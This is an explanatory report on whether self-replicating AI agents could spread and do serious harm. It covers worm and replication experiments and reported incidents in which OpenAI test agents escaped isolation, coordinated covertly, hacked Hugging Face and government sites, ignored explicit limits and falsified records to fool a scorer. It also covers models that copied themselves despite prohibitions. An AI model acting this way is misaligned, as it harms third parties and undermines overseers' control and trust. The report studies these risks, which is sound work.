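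The worm could also use flaws discovered after its model was trained. The researchers set up three extra machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and let the worm read the public descriptions. It took control in 41 of 67 attempts. This result is more worrying than the overall success rate, because many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix, and a worm like this could break in before they do.

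The growth equation predicts that a worm will spread exponentially at first. This one spread at a roughly steady rate, averaging about three machines a day, and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. We can't infer much from a network of 33 machines about growth on the internet, where there would always be another machine to try. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every self-copying program will keep doubling.

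### Cheap household devices

Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm needed data-centre chips. The research behind Anthropic's botnet warning tested whether an AI could do without them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) describes several experiments on the kind of hardware people have at home.

First they checked whether such hardware could run a useful model. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Google's open-weight Gemma 4 model, which has 26 billion weights, so they split it across all 15. The model worked, but very slowly, producing 0.39 tokens a second, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

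People had to set up the TV boxes, so the researchers next tested whether a model could install another model on unfamiliar hardware. A Qwen model with 9 billion weights managed this on eight of nine kinds of device, but it was far from reliable. In a test over several generations, the first generation succeeded only 45% of the time. The researchers then let each generation leave notes for the next about what had gone wrong, and later generations succeeded 61% to 84% of the time. Letting the small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice didn't help, 华尔街见闻 reports, because the small model couldn't work out what to ask when it got stuck.

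The notes let a population improve without anyone retraining the model. A worm that had trouble infecting one brand of TV box could pass on what it learned, making that brand easier for later copies to infect. The notes would have to be correct, though, and mistakes could spread just as easily.

Finally, the researchers tested all the steps together in a simulation. They set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open model that completed all the steps. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and seven in the other. Smaller models could do the individual steps but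 couldn't complete the whole sequence.

GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either, but installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on each device. So no experiment showed what the warning describes, a small model spreading itself across small devices. GLM-5.2 was capable enough to spread, and the smaller model could run on the TV boxes. Anthropic is concerned that a single model will soon be able to do both.

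Gregory Kurtzer, who founded Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, thought the experiment didn't justify the publicity. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the researchers told the agents to spread, and the target devices required no password. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still hadn't shown what the headline claimed.

His complaint about the instructions is the weakest, because the experiment tested what models can do, and a criminal would give the same instructions. His objection about the missing passwords is fair, since the worm didn't have to do any real hacking. But the hacking may be the easiest part to add. A botnet called Kimwolf, which wasn't an AI, has already infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes like the ones Anthropic bought. His last point is the strongest, because the headline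 was about small models and no small model completed the test.

Zhou and Freeman call their tests simplified and agree that small models can't yet spread their own weights. They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and they think small models may be able to copy themselves this way soon afterwards. In early December, it was still too soon to call that forecast wrong.

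In Palisade's tests in May, a model with 27 billion weights hacked into a server and copied itself there, succeeding in a third of its attempts. That doesn't mean the forecast has already come true, because the server had a powerful chip, a standard operating system and plenty of disk space, all of which a TV box lacks. The forecast could also come true without much changing in the real world, because a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on the simulated network would still have to get past real security and then run entirely on hardware like the 15 TV boxes.

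Such a worm would spread slowly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy would probably take a day or more. Internet providers could also spot the traffic, because even a small model takes up several gigabytes and TV boxes don't normally send each other files that large. The providers could then cut off the infected customers. Manufacturers could make the devices harder to break into, and Britain already bans weak default passwords on them. If these measures removed copies faster than new ones appeared, the worm would die out.

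According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic wants people to make their systems harder to infect, but also to prepare for a world where self-copying AI worms are "here to stay". Many cheap devices never get security updates, and their owners are unlikely to notice unusual activity at night on a device such as a TV box.

### How much a slow copy could do

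If the worm did spread, a copy running around the clock on 15 TV boxes at 0.39 tokens a second would produce about 34,000 tokens a day. Epoch AI estimated that people think at a rate of about 240,000 tokens per working day, so the copy would do about a seventh as much thinking as one person.

In practice it would do even less, because models use a lot of tokens. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million to finish a software task that takes a person an hour. At 34,000 tokens a day, the same task would take the TV boxes between three days and a month. Gemma 4 is also much less capable than the best models, so it might need more tokens or never finish. To copy itself once a day, an agent would have to find a device, break into it and fix any installation problems in about 34,000 tokens.

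Speed matters more for hacking than for most work. A defender who finds an intruder may respond within hours, and by then the copy would have written only a few thousand tokens. Arguments about machines that attack faster than people can react therefore don't apply to it.

Many copies could do more. A worm that infected two million devices, as Kimwolf did, could run about 133,000 copies. Together they would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, or 4.5 billion a day. (华尔街见闻 gives 80,000 tokens a second, which doesn't follow from 0.39 tokens a second per copy.) If they were as efficient as GPT-5, they could do as much software work in a day as 560 to 5,600 people.

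Even the lower figure is a lot more people than most criminal gangs have. But it's far below a million hackers, and it depends on a small model doing work that it probably couldn't. The copies also couldn't easily work together to finish one urgent job faster, since each step would still take just as long. OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 4,000 times as many tokens a day in total.

According to Stanciuc, the whole network of two million devices would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the prices Palisade quotes, renting 40 H100s would cost between $100 and $160 an hour. The chips would also be much faster for any single task, because a model running on a few chips in one building doesn't have to pass its work between 15 TV boxes. A criminal who wanted AI to do a lot of hacking would do better to rent the chips, or steal the money to rent them, than to build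 a worm.

The worm would have one big advantage in that nobody could turn it off by closing an account, which could make it a lasting nuisance. It could become more serious if small models got much better or household devices got much faster, and both are likely to happen to some extent. But making each copy ten times faster would still give it only 340,000 tokens a day, roughly one and a half times as much thinking as a person does in a working day.

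Token output is only one measure of what an attacker can do. An attacker with two million hijacked devices can also flood a website with traffic, as ordinary botnets already do without AI, or make all the devices stop working at once. Neither attack requires much reasoning.

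## Tests and real incidents in which models acted without being told to

Palisade, the Toronto team and Anthropic all told their models to spread, and a malicious person could do the same. But far more people use agents for ordinary work than want to release one that copies itself. If an ordinary task can lead a model to copy itself or hack, the danger doesn't depend on anyone being malicious.

### Copying as a way to do the job

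In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models routine jobs in which copying themselves might help. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster, a group of computers that work as one system. In the first test, requests from users piled up, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. The instructions didn't mention copying, but the agent could start more copies of itself, which is how a human engineer would normally fix the problem. The researchers therefore treated copying as a bad sign only when a model made more copies than the job needed, and they counted how often each model did this over ten trials.

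Claude Sonnet 4 made two copies in every trial, which was enough. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion weights, made too many in all ten trials, averaging 6.6. GPT-4o made too many in only one trial, but it made 38 copies in total, so if it made two in each of the other nine trials, it made 20 in that one. Ten trials could easily miss this behavior in a model that makes too many copies only one time in fifty.

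In the second test, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service to save resources, and the agent's job was to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 now made too many copies in nine trials out of ten. Zhang and colleagues think the threat to the agent's survival caused this. But the agent was itself the service it had been told to keep available, so an obedient agent and one that wanted to survive would have done much the same thing. The counts from this test are also hard to interpret, because several models copied themselves successfully in most trials but have a recorded total of zero copies.

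A variation on the first test better distinguishes obedience from self-preservation. The researchers told the agents not to use any of the cluster's resources, which prohibited copying. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in nine of ten trials without this instruction and in two of ten with it. When the researchers added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten. The difference of one trial is very weak evidence that the threat had an effect.

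The prohibition had a much larger effect, at least on some models. One version of Qwen3 ignored it and copied itself in nine trials out of ten. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models obeyed perfectly, but in their results only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, while Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial. So some models will break an explicit rule to finish a job, whether or not their survival is threatened.

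The study found that more than half the models showed a strong tendency towards "uncontrolled" self-replication. "Uncontrolled" is too strong a word, because all the copies stayed on their owner's cluster, where the owner could delete them. For Claude and GPT models, which run on their developers' servers, a "copy" didn't include the weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier report from the same laboratory, used the same kind of test and has the same limitation. An agent that makes too many copies with tools its owner gave it wastes resources, but that is very different from breaking into a stranger's computer.

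### Three copies with conflicting orders

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model used self-replicating malware on one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Each copy ran on its own virtual computer. All three had to rewrite the same piece of shared software in another programming language, but their goals conflicted. Anthropic designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use.

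Malware of this kind is a small program that doesn't contain the model that wrote it, so this wasn't autonomous replication. In some ways such malware is a simpler route to harm, because a worm like Slammer can run almost anywhere and keep spreading after someone turns the model off.

The experiment also suggests that a million copies might not work together. These three had identical weights and still worked against each other, because they had different jobs. Anthropic set up the conflict on purpose, but a company could easily create one by accident, for example if two departments gave their agents incompatible instructions about the same database.

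### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove that it got in. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to know the most its models could do. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve this way, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

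OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to isolate from the internet and from each other. Some got out by exploiting flaws in software in OpenAI's test environment. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, after six days at OpenAI's offices. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

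The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had found the text. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and identified private data on Hugging Face as a possible source of information about how it worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

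The agents had fairly ordinary reasons to coordinate, whereas Karnofsky had asked his readers to suppose that AI systems would do so "for some weird reason". OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and agents stuck on different tasks all had the same problem with the scorer. One agent wrote up its findings for a successor with a larger budget, and the successor then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Agents about to run out of time volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, to get information for the rest. METR noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work.

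The agents were poorly coordinated, though, and some crashed their own machines. Agents ignored each other's requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

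The agents' scruples changed their behaviour in small ways. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person), but they went on hacking the company that hosted the dataset. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it thought its next step would do unauthorised harm, then carried on after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Testing the first agent alone might have shown that it was cautious. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the more general point that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe as a group.

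According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of source code and some private test data. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also proposed a malicious change to some of Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description, but the change never became part of the company's software. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so tampering with those models could have spread the harm much further. By this report's definitions, the attack was at most a small example of a costly disaster.

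### How long it took anyone to notice

Hugging Face locked the agents out two days after they first ran code on its servers. OpenAI took much longer to realise that the attackers were its own agents, even though it had been getting warnings for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left the first message for other agents | Nobody noticed |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed, but the significance didn't reach the people in charge of incidents |
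| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | An alert went off, and staff on call decided there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Began leaving messages again and got back onto the internet | Nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
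| 16 July | Were still active inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face announced the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI didn't discover what its agents had been doing until 12 days after they got back onto the internet, and nine days after they first ran code at Hugging Face. That delay is fairly ordinary, since companies typically take about 10 days to detect an intruder, according to the figure Palisade cites. It's still alarming, because OpenAI knew better than almost anyone what its models could do, and the agents were running on its own computers. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

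Wiping the messages in early July didn't help for long, because it didn't remove what the research model had already learned. During part of the model's training, agents could leave messages and reach the internet, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

The incident fits METR's conclusion in its Frontier Risk Report quite well: agents could start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't keep it going against a company determined to shut it down. Once OpenAI understood what was going on, it stopped the active tests almost at once, and by 23 July it had reportedly shut down every job using that family of models. (It then found one more version running, and shut that down on 29 July.)

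But METR's conclusion depends heavily on its condition. In early July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. The staff fixed the immediate problem and restarted the tests two days later. The agents hardly tried to hide from people. METR found that they often discussed how to get around automatic security checks, but only rarely and weakly discussed how to avoid human attention. They survived because nobody was treating them as a threat. Nobody knows how long they would have lasted if they had been hiding.

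The agents did have some ability to hide. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 whose records METR examined had falsified part of those records. All the cases METR found were small experiments aimed at fooling the scorer. METR can't rule out subtler cases, partly because the records were far too long for people to read. It relied on AI agents to analyse them, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

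### Whether any agent got away

Neither METR's findings nor OpenAI's account of the incident describes an agent copying its weights to an outside computer. The agents put small programs on Hugging Face's servers and on a rented machine belonging to someone else, and sent those programs instructions. The models themselves kept running on OpenAI's hardware, so when OpenAI turned them off, no model was left running outside to direct the programs.

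METR's report is weak evidence on this point by itself, because it did not cover the extent of the break-in or anything that happened after 13 July. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, though it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

The incident also doesn't show whether the agents could have taken their weights. They were trying to get a better score, and copying themselves to somebody else's server wouldn't have helped. By 19 July, they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and could access credentials for other internal systems. OpenAI locked down the weights afterwards, which suggests it saw a risk that they could be taken.

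The earlier agents' knowledge did survive, in files they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these files and used them to regain administrator access to the internal service. This is a little like the personality self-replicators described earlier, except that nobody had to copy even a personality. A new agent with a similar problem could read the files and continue the earlier agents' work. As long as OpenAI kept launching new agents, this could continue after any particular agent was gone, even if none of them escaped.

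### Other websites and other agents

In September, it became clear that the attack on Hugging Face wasn't a one-off. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents that were apparently doing a web research test and had permission to use the internet. They worked out that they could edit public wikis, and spent weeks using them to exchange thousands of messages about the test. Days later, *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (Reuters, 2026) reported that agents had used more than ten other websites in this way. Reuters noted that this didn't amount to hacking, and it is closer to vandalism or to passing notes in an exam.

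Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI oversight, then found cases that did involve hacking. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked sites including those of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a crime statistics office and a university library. The Australian government announced separately that OpenAI's agents had broken into an agency holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agents saw non-public information and gained the ability to write files to the agency's servers. The break-in happened in June, but the government said OpenAI didn't tell it until 10 September.

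The agents Transluce studied were doing ordinary data retrieval, and when they couldn't find what they wanted on a public page, they tried to break in. An agent that does this while looking up health statistics might do it during many other tasks. These cases weaken the most comforting explanation of the July attack, which is that OpenAI asked its agents to hack and they hacked the wrong target.

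Transluce found strong evidence of such activity from March onwards, some of which continued until at least 16 September, a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls. The latest activity seemed to include failed attempts to hack a cryptocurrency exchange and trade on it. This matters because an agent that could steal money could rent its own servers. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was still running agents that behaved like this, so the activity doesn't show that any had escaped.

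OpenAI and Anthropic have both had this problem. Anthropic's Claude gained access to three real organisations during tests, and the Cooperative AI Foundation describes Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing an open-source software maintainer to accept malware.

### "It's not gone rogue"

The day after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the hack, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, "It's not gone rogue." He said that OpenAI had given the system a task and that it had cheated to complete it. A week later, Fortune (2026) went further and wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A Hugging Face employee who had helped to investigate said that the agent hadn't been trying to break things.

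Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed with Woodward in the same article. He accepted that the model hadn't developed malicious goals of its own, but thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended. In his view, hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

The evidence that came out in August mostly favours Hobbhahn. The instructions limited the agents to one flaw in one program, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was off limits before attacking it anyway. Those agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, so "it did what it was told" is wrong. But Woodward is right about motive. Nothing in the record suggests that the agents hated anyone or wanted power for its own sake, and their interest in Hugging Face declined when they found little there about the scorer.

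Whether this was a "loss of control" depends on the definition. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. For Bengio and colleagues, the term means that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI regained control within days, though it had to investigate, rebuild some systems and pause some of its training. So it had lost control of its agents for a while but could still stop them.

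An agent's motive affects how much damage it is likely to do, even though it makes no difference to the victim. Agents that want a test score have no reason to black out a country, and they stop when the test ends. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, would have no reason to stop. In July there was already some drift toward open-ended goals. METR had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. By its classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, but 66 also had a broader interest in gaining credentials or infrastructure that the group could share, which would be useful for almost any goal.

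The tendency also depends heavily on the setting. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ordinary ChatGPT. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and it took only one agent to start the exchange of messages and one to find the way into Hugging Face's servers, because the others copied them.

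### How much ability it took

Nobody who has described these agents thinks they were superhuman at most intellectual work. They wasted days because they misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be as capable. So an AI doesn't need to be better than people at most intellectual work to break into a real company without anyone asking it to.

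The agents were very good at hacking. Woodward says they didn't invent any wholly new method, but stood out for combining several flaws and persisting. Some of those flaws were previously unknown, and the agents found and used them within days, so they were at least faster than "a competent human hacker". But their task was easier than OpenAI's description of "hardened" systems implies. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test environment didn't seem particularly well sandboxed or monitored, and a company whose agents have escaped has an incentive to emphasize their skill over its own weak security.

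The number of agents seems to have mattered as much as their skill. METR thinks the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, however long it ran. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to ruin its own chances of success, which a lone agent could do only once. This is the best real example so far of the argument from scale, and it involved hundreds of agents rather than millions.

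But OpenAI supplied the chips and launched new agents when old ones finished, so none of them had to earn or steal anything to keep running. The incident therefore provides very little evidence about whether models could survive alone, although it is strong evidence that they will hack without being told to.

Breaking something by accident takes even less ability. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents sent so much traffic through one of OpenAI's internal services that it stopped working. They had no reason to want that, since they were using the service to talk to each other. OpenAI had to rebuild it, and a few tests started late. If agents overloaded a system that a hospital or a power company depended on, the consequences would depend much less on the agents' intelligence than on how quickly people could find a way to work without the system.

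## What past cyberattacks and outages did to infrastructure

The last two of the four claims are that rogue copies could do enormous harm and that people wouldn't recover from it. Nobody can black out a country to test these claims, so the evidence has to come from past incidents. Worms have spread across the internet since 1988, states have attacked power grids and water systems, and companies have broken a lot of infrastructure by accident.

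### Worms with no intelligence at all

The four worms in this table couldn't plan or learn, but all of them got a long way before people could stop them.

| Worm | How far and fast it spread | Harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | Up to 6,000 computers within hours | Lost computing and staff time, costing $200 to $53,000 per site | Most sites were clean within two days |
| Slammer, January 2003 | More than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes | Cancelled flights, failed cash machines, network outages | Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour |
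| WannaCry, May 2017 | Up to 10,000 computers an hour | About $4 billion, and an estimated 19,000 cancelled medical appointments in England | A researcher stopped it the same day, and most hospitals recovered within days |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Hundreds of companies, some of whose networks failed within minutes | About $10 billion | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in 10 days and recovered fully in nearly two months |

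The Morris worm, released by a graduate student, was the mildest. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reported in *Computer Security* (1989) that the worm did no permanent damage but could have been far more destructive with a few changes to the program. According to GAO, the internet then linked just over 60,000 computers, so the worm reached up to a tenth of them. The clean-up costs come from court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*

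The Slammer worm had no instructions to damage anything, but its copies sent out so much traffic that they overloaded the networks around them, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). In Bellevue, Washington, the terminals that emergency call staff used to enter data stopped working. The congestion also slowed the worm, because its copies were competing for the same connections. Slammer had infected nearly every machine it could by the time network operators began blocking its traffic, so blocking cleared the congestion but prevented few infections. Blocking was unusually easy because Slammer used a network port that few people needed. If it had used the port for ordinary web pages, Moore and colleagues write, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did.

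WannaCry locked files and demanded a ransom. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and staff who had lost their email coordinated by phone and WhatsApp. Four days later, only two hospitals were still diverting patients. This was partly luck, because the attack came on a Friday, just before most family doctors closed for the weekend, and a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped the worm from locking more machines. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, according to Business Matters, although they cancelled urgent referrals for at least 139 people who might have had cancer.

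NotPetya was much worse, because Russian military intelligence had built it to destroy data. It demanded a ransom, but paying did not recover the data. The target was Ukraine, but the worm spread to foreign companies that did business there, and even to Russia's state oil company. Fortune (2018) reported that the White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history". Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) report in *NotPetya* that the worm paralysed 17 of the 76 ports of Maersk, which ran nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Staff switched to paper records and took bookings over WhatsApp, and Maersk said it lost only 20% of its shipping volume during the outage.

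Maersk's recovery from NotPetya nearly went badly wrong because the malware wiped all but one of the about 150 servers that held the map of its network. The servers had been each other's backups. The one that survived, in Ghana, had been disconnected by a power cut. The internet connection there was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the data to Britain by plane.

The damage also reached companies that NotPetya never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that losses among the victims' customers made the total drop in profits four times as large. But those customers didn't cut jobs or investment, because they could borrow from their banks. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021), by the same economists, points out that the damage could have been worse if the worm had hit the banks too.

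The most expensive cyberattack in history cost about as much as the world economy produced in an hour in 2017. Output that year was about $80 trillion, or roughly $9 billion an hour.

Luck affected how much people lost more than whether they recovered. Slammer's author could have programmed it to erase the machines it infected, and Maersk would have taken much longer to recover from NotPetya without the power cut in Ghana. But NotPetya did erase its victims' data, and other big victims, such as the drug maker Merck and a subsidiary of FedEx, recovered too.

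Microsoft had released fixes for the flaws that Slammer and WannaCry exploited, but many organisations hadn't installed them. An AI worm that found new flaws would be harder to keep out. Recovering from it might not be much harder, though, because rebuilding a computer from a backup takes about the same work however clever the program that erased it was. Recovery would be harder if the worm also found and destroyed the backups.

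### Attacks on power, fuel, water and hospitals

The worms mostly damaged data. Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of the December 2015 attack on Ukraine, the first confirmed cyberattack to cut off electricity. The attackers struck three regional power companies within half an hour, and about 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They also wiped computers to slow repairs. But workers could go to the substations and switch the power back on by hand, and even in the worst-hit areas the outage lasted only about six hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*. The computers took much longer to fix, and two months later all three companies were still operating with restrictions.

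A year after that attack, malware automatically cut power to part of Kyiv. According to *Industroyer*, published by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, the city lost about a fifth of its electricity consumption for just over an hour. The blackout was shorter than the one the year before, although the attack was more sophisticated. Experts feared that the same malware could have caused blackouts lasting days or damaged equipment, but neither happened.

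An attacker can stop a physical system without reaching its controls. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on America's East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and panic buying emptied thousands of petrol stations. In November 2026, Britain's welfare department took its online benefits and pensions services offline after a cyber incident. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that this disrupted access for millions of people. Emerson Brooking, a security expert quoted in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), expects responders to a much larger attack to disconnect more and more systems to be safe. Disconnecting systems is one of the best defences against a worm, but it can cause much of the disruption.

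Hospitals are less able than petrol stations to wait out an outage. In June 2024, criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 operations, and Synnovis needed months to restore everything. A year later, one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed, among other factors. Establishing this took an investigation, so the lack of reported harm from WannaCry is less reassuring. A delayed cancer referral could shorten someone's life without anyone connecting it to the worm.

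In the summer of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, hackers probably working for Iran attacked American water systems. They targeted more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption to water supplies or treatment, but Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reports that some utilities told people to boil their water and some ran equipment by hand. At around the same time, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026), hackers backed by Iran shut down a small British power plant for four days. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier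 to attack*, notes that the country's wider power supply was unaffected.

The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. If all 12 states had as many targets as Minnesota, the hackers would have gone after about 360 systems, or a quarter of one per cent of the national total. That could still affect many people if the targets included a big city's system. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) also describes the attacks as "months in the making".

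These attacks are more informative than most, because a country at war has an obvious motive to do serious damage. Iran may have held back for fear of retaliation, in which case we can learn little from them about what was possible. But if the hackers were doing their best, months of work by a government led only to some boil-water notices.

### Breakdowns with no attacker

Accidents have caused some of the largest disruptions. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

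The CrowdStrike update hit more than 100 times as many machines as Slammer, and it didn't have to spread because customers had already installed the company's software. It was the kind of shared failure that Bales warns about. Most customers were working again within days, but the update hadn't erased anything.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 better shows what a large grid failure is like. Voltage rose out of control, and within seconds the grid collapsed across two countries with nearly 60 million people. Trains stopped and phone networks failed. The press linked at least seven deaths to the blackout, some from generator fumes. Engineers had restored nearly all the supply by the next morning. It helped greatly that the equipment was undamaged and that France and Morocco could send power for the restart.

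*Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) describes a week in November 2026 when a technical failure grounded flights across the United States and a network change at Microsoft left some people without reliable email for more than 24 hours. Officials found no evidence that either was an attack. Infrastructure evidently breaks quite easily, but the people who run it have had a lot of practice restoring it, and an attack would also have to overcome that.

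### Estimates of a long blackout

No cyberattack has caused a long blackout, so estimates of what one would do rely on hypothetical scenarios. The best-known is *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, malware damages 50 generators that supply the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power. Some get it back within 24 hours, while others wait for weeks. Deaths rise because safety systems fail. The estimated economic loss is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

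The researchers called the scenario improbable but technologically possible. It assumes that the attackers can prepare undetected for a long time and then physically damage dozens of generators at about the same time. Stuxnet took years of planning and broke only one type of machine at one site. Generators at different power stations vary much more. If the attack switched the generators off without damaging them, the blackout might look more like Spain's.

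Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyber threats, criticised this kind of scenario in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013). He argued from research on blackouts, natural disasters and the wartime bombing of cities that people rarely panic and societies rarely collapse. William Banks, a law professor, told Skinner that a successful attack on part of the American grid might leave customers without power for "days or weeks". Lloyd's gives a similar estimate of how long the power would be off, but assumes a very large area.

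Hurricane Maria caused a much longer blackout in Puerto Rico in 2017. The whole island lost power, and the last customers waited about 11 months to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than normal died in the six months after the storm, or about one in every 1,100 residents. The blackout can't explain all of those deaths, because the hurricane also destroyed homes and roads. But the island got fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and many people left, which may have kept the number of deaths down.

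A country that lost power everywhere might get much less help. Skinner describes a 2018 study in which US government advisers considered an outage "beyond modern experience". They noted that a hospital might get its power back first and still be unable to open because it had no water or sewage service. They also found that nobody understood well enough how services depend on one another, or how long each could run without electricity. Any precise estimate of deaths from a long national blackout is therefore hard to trust.

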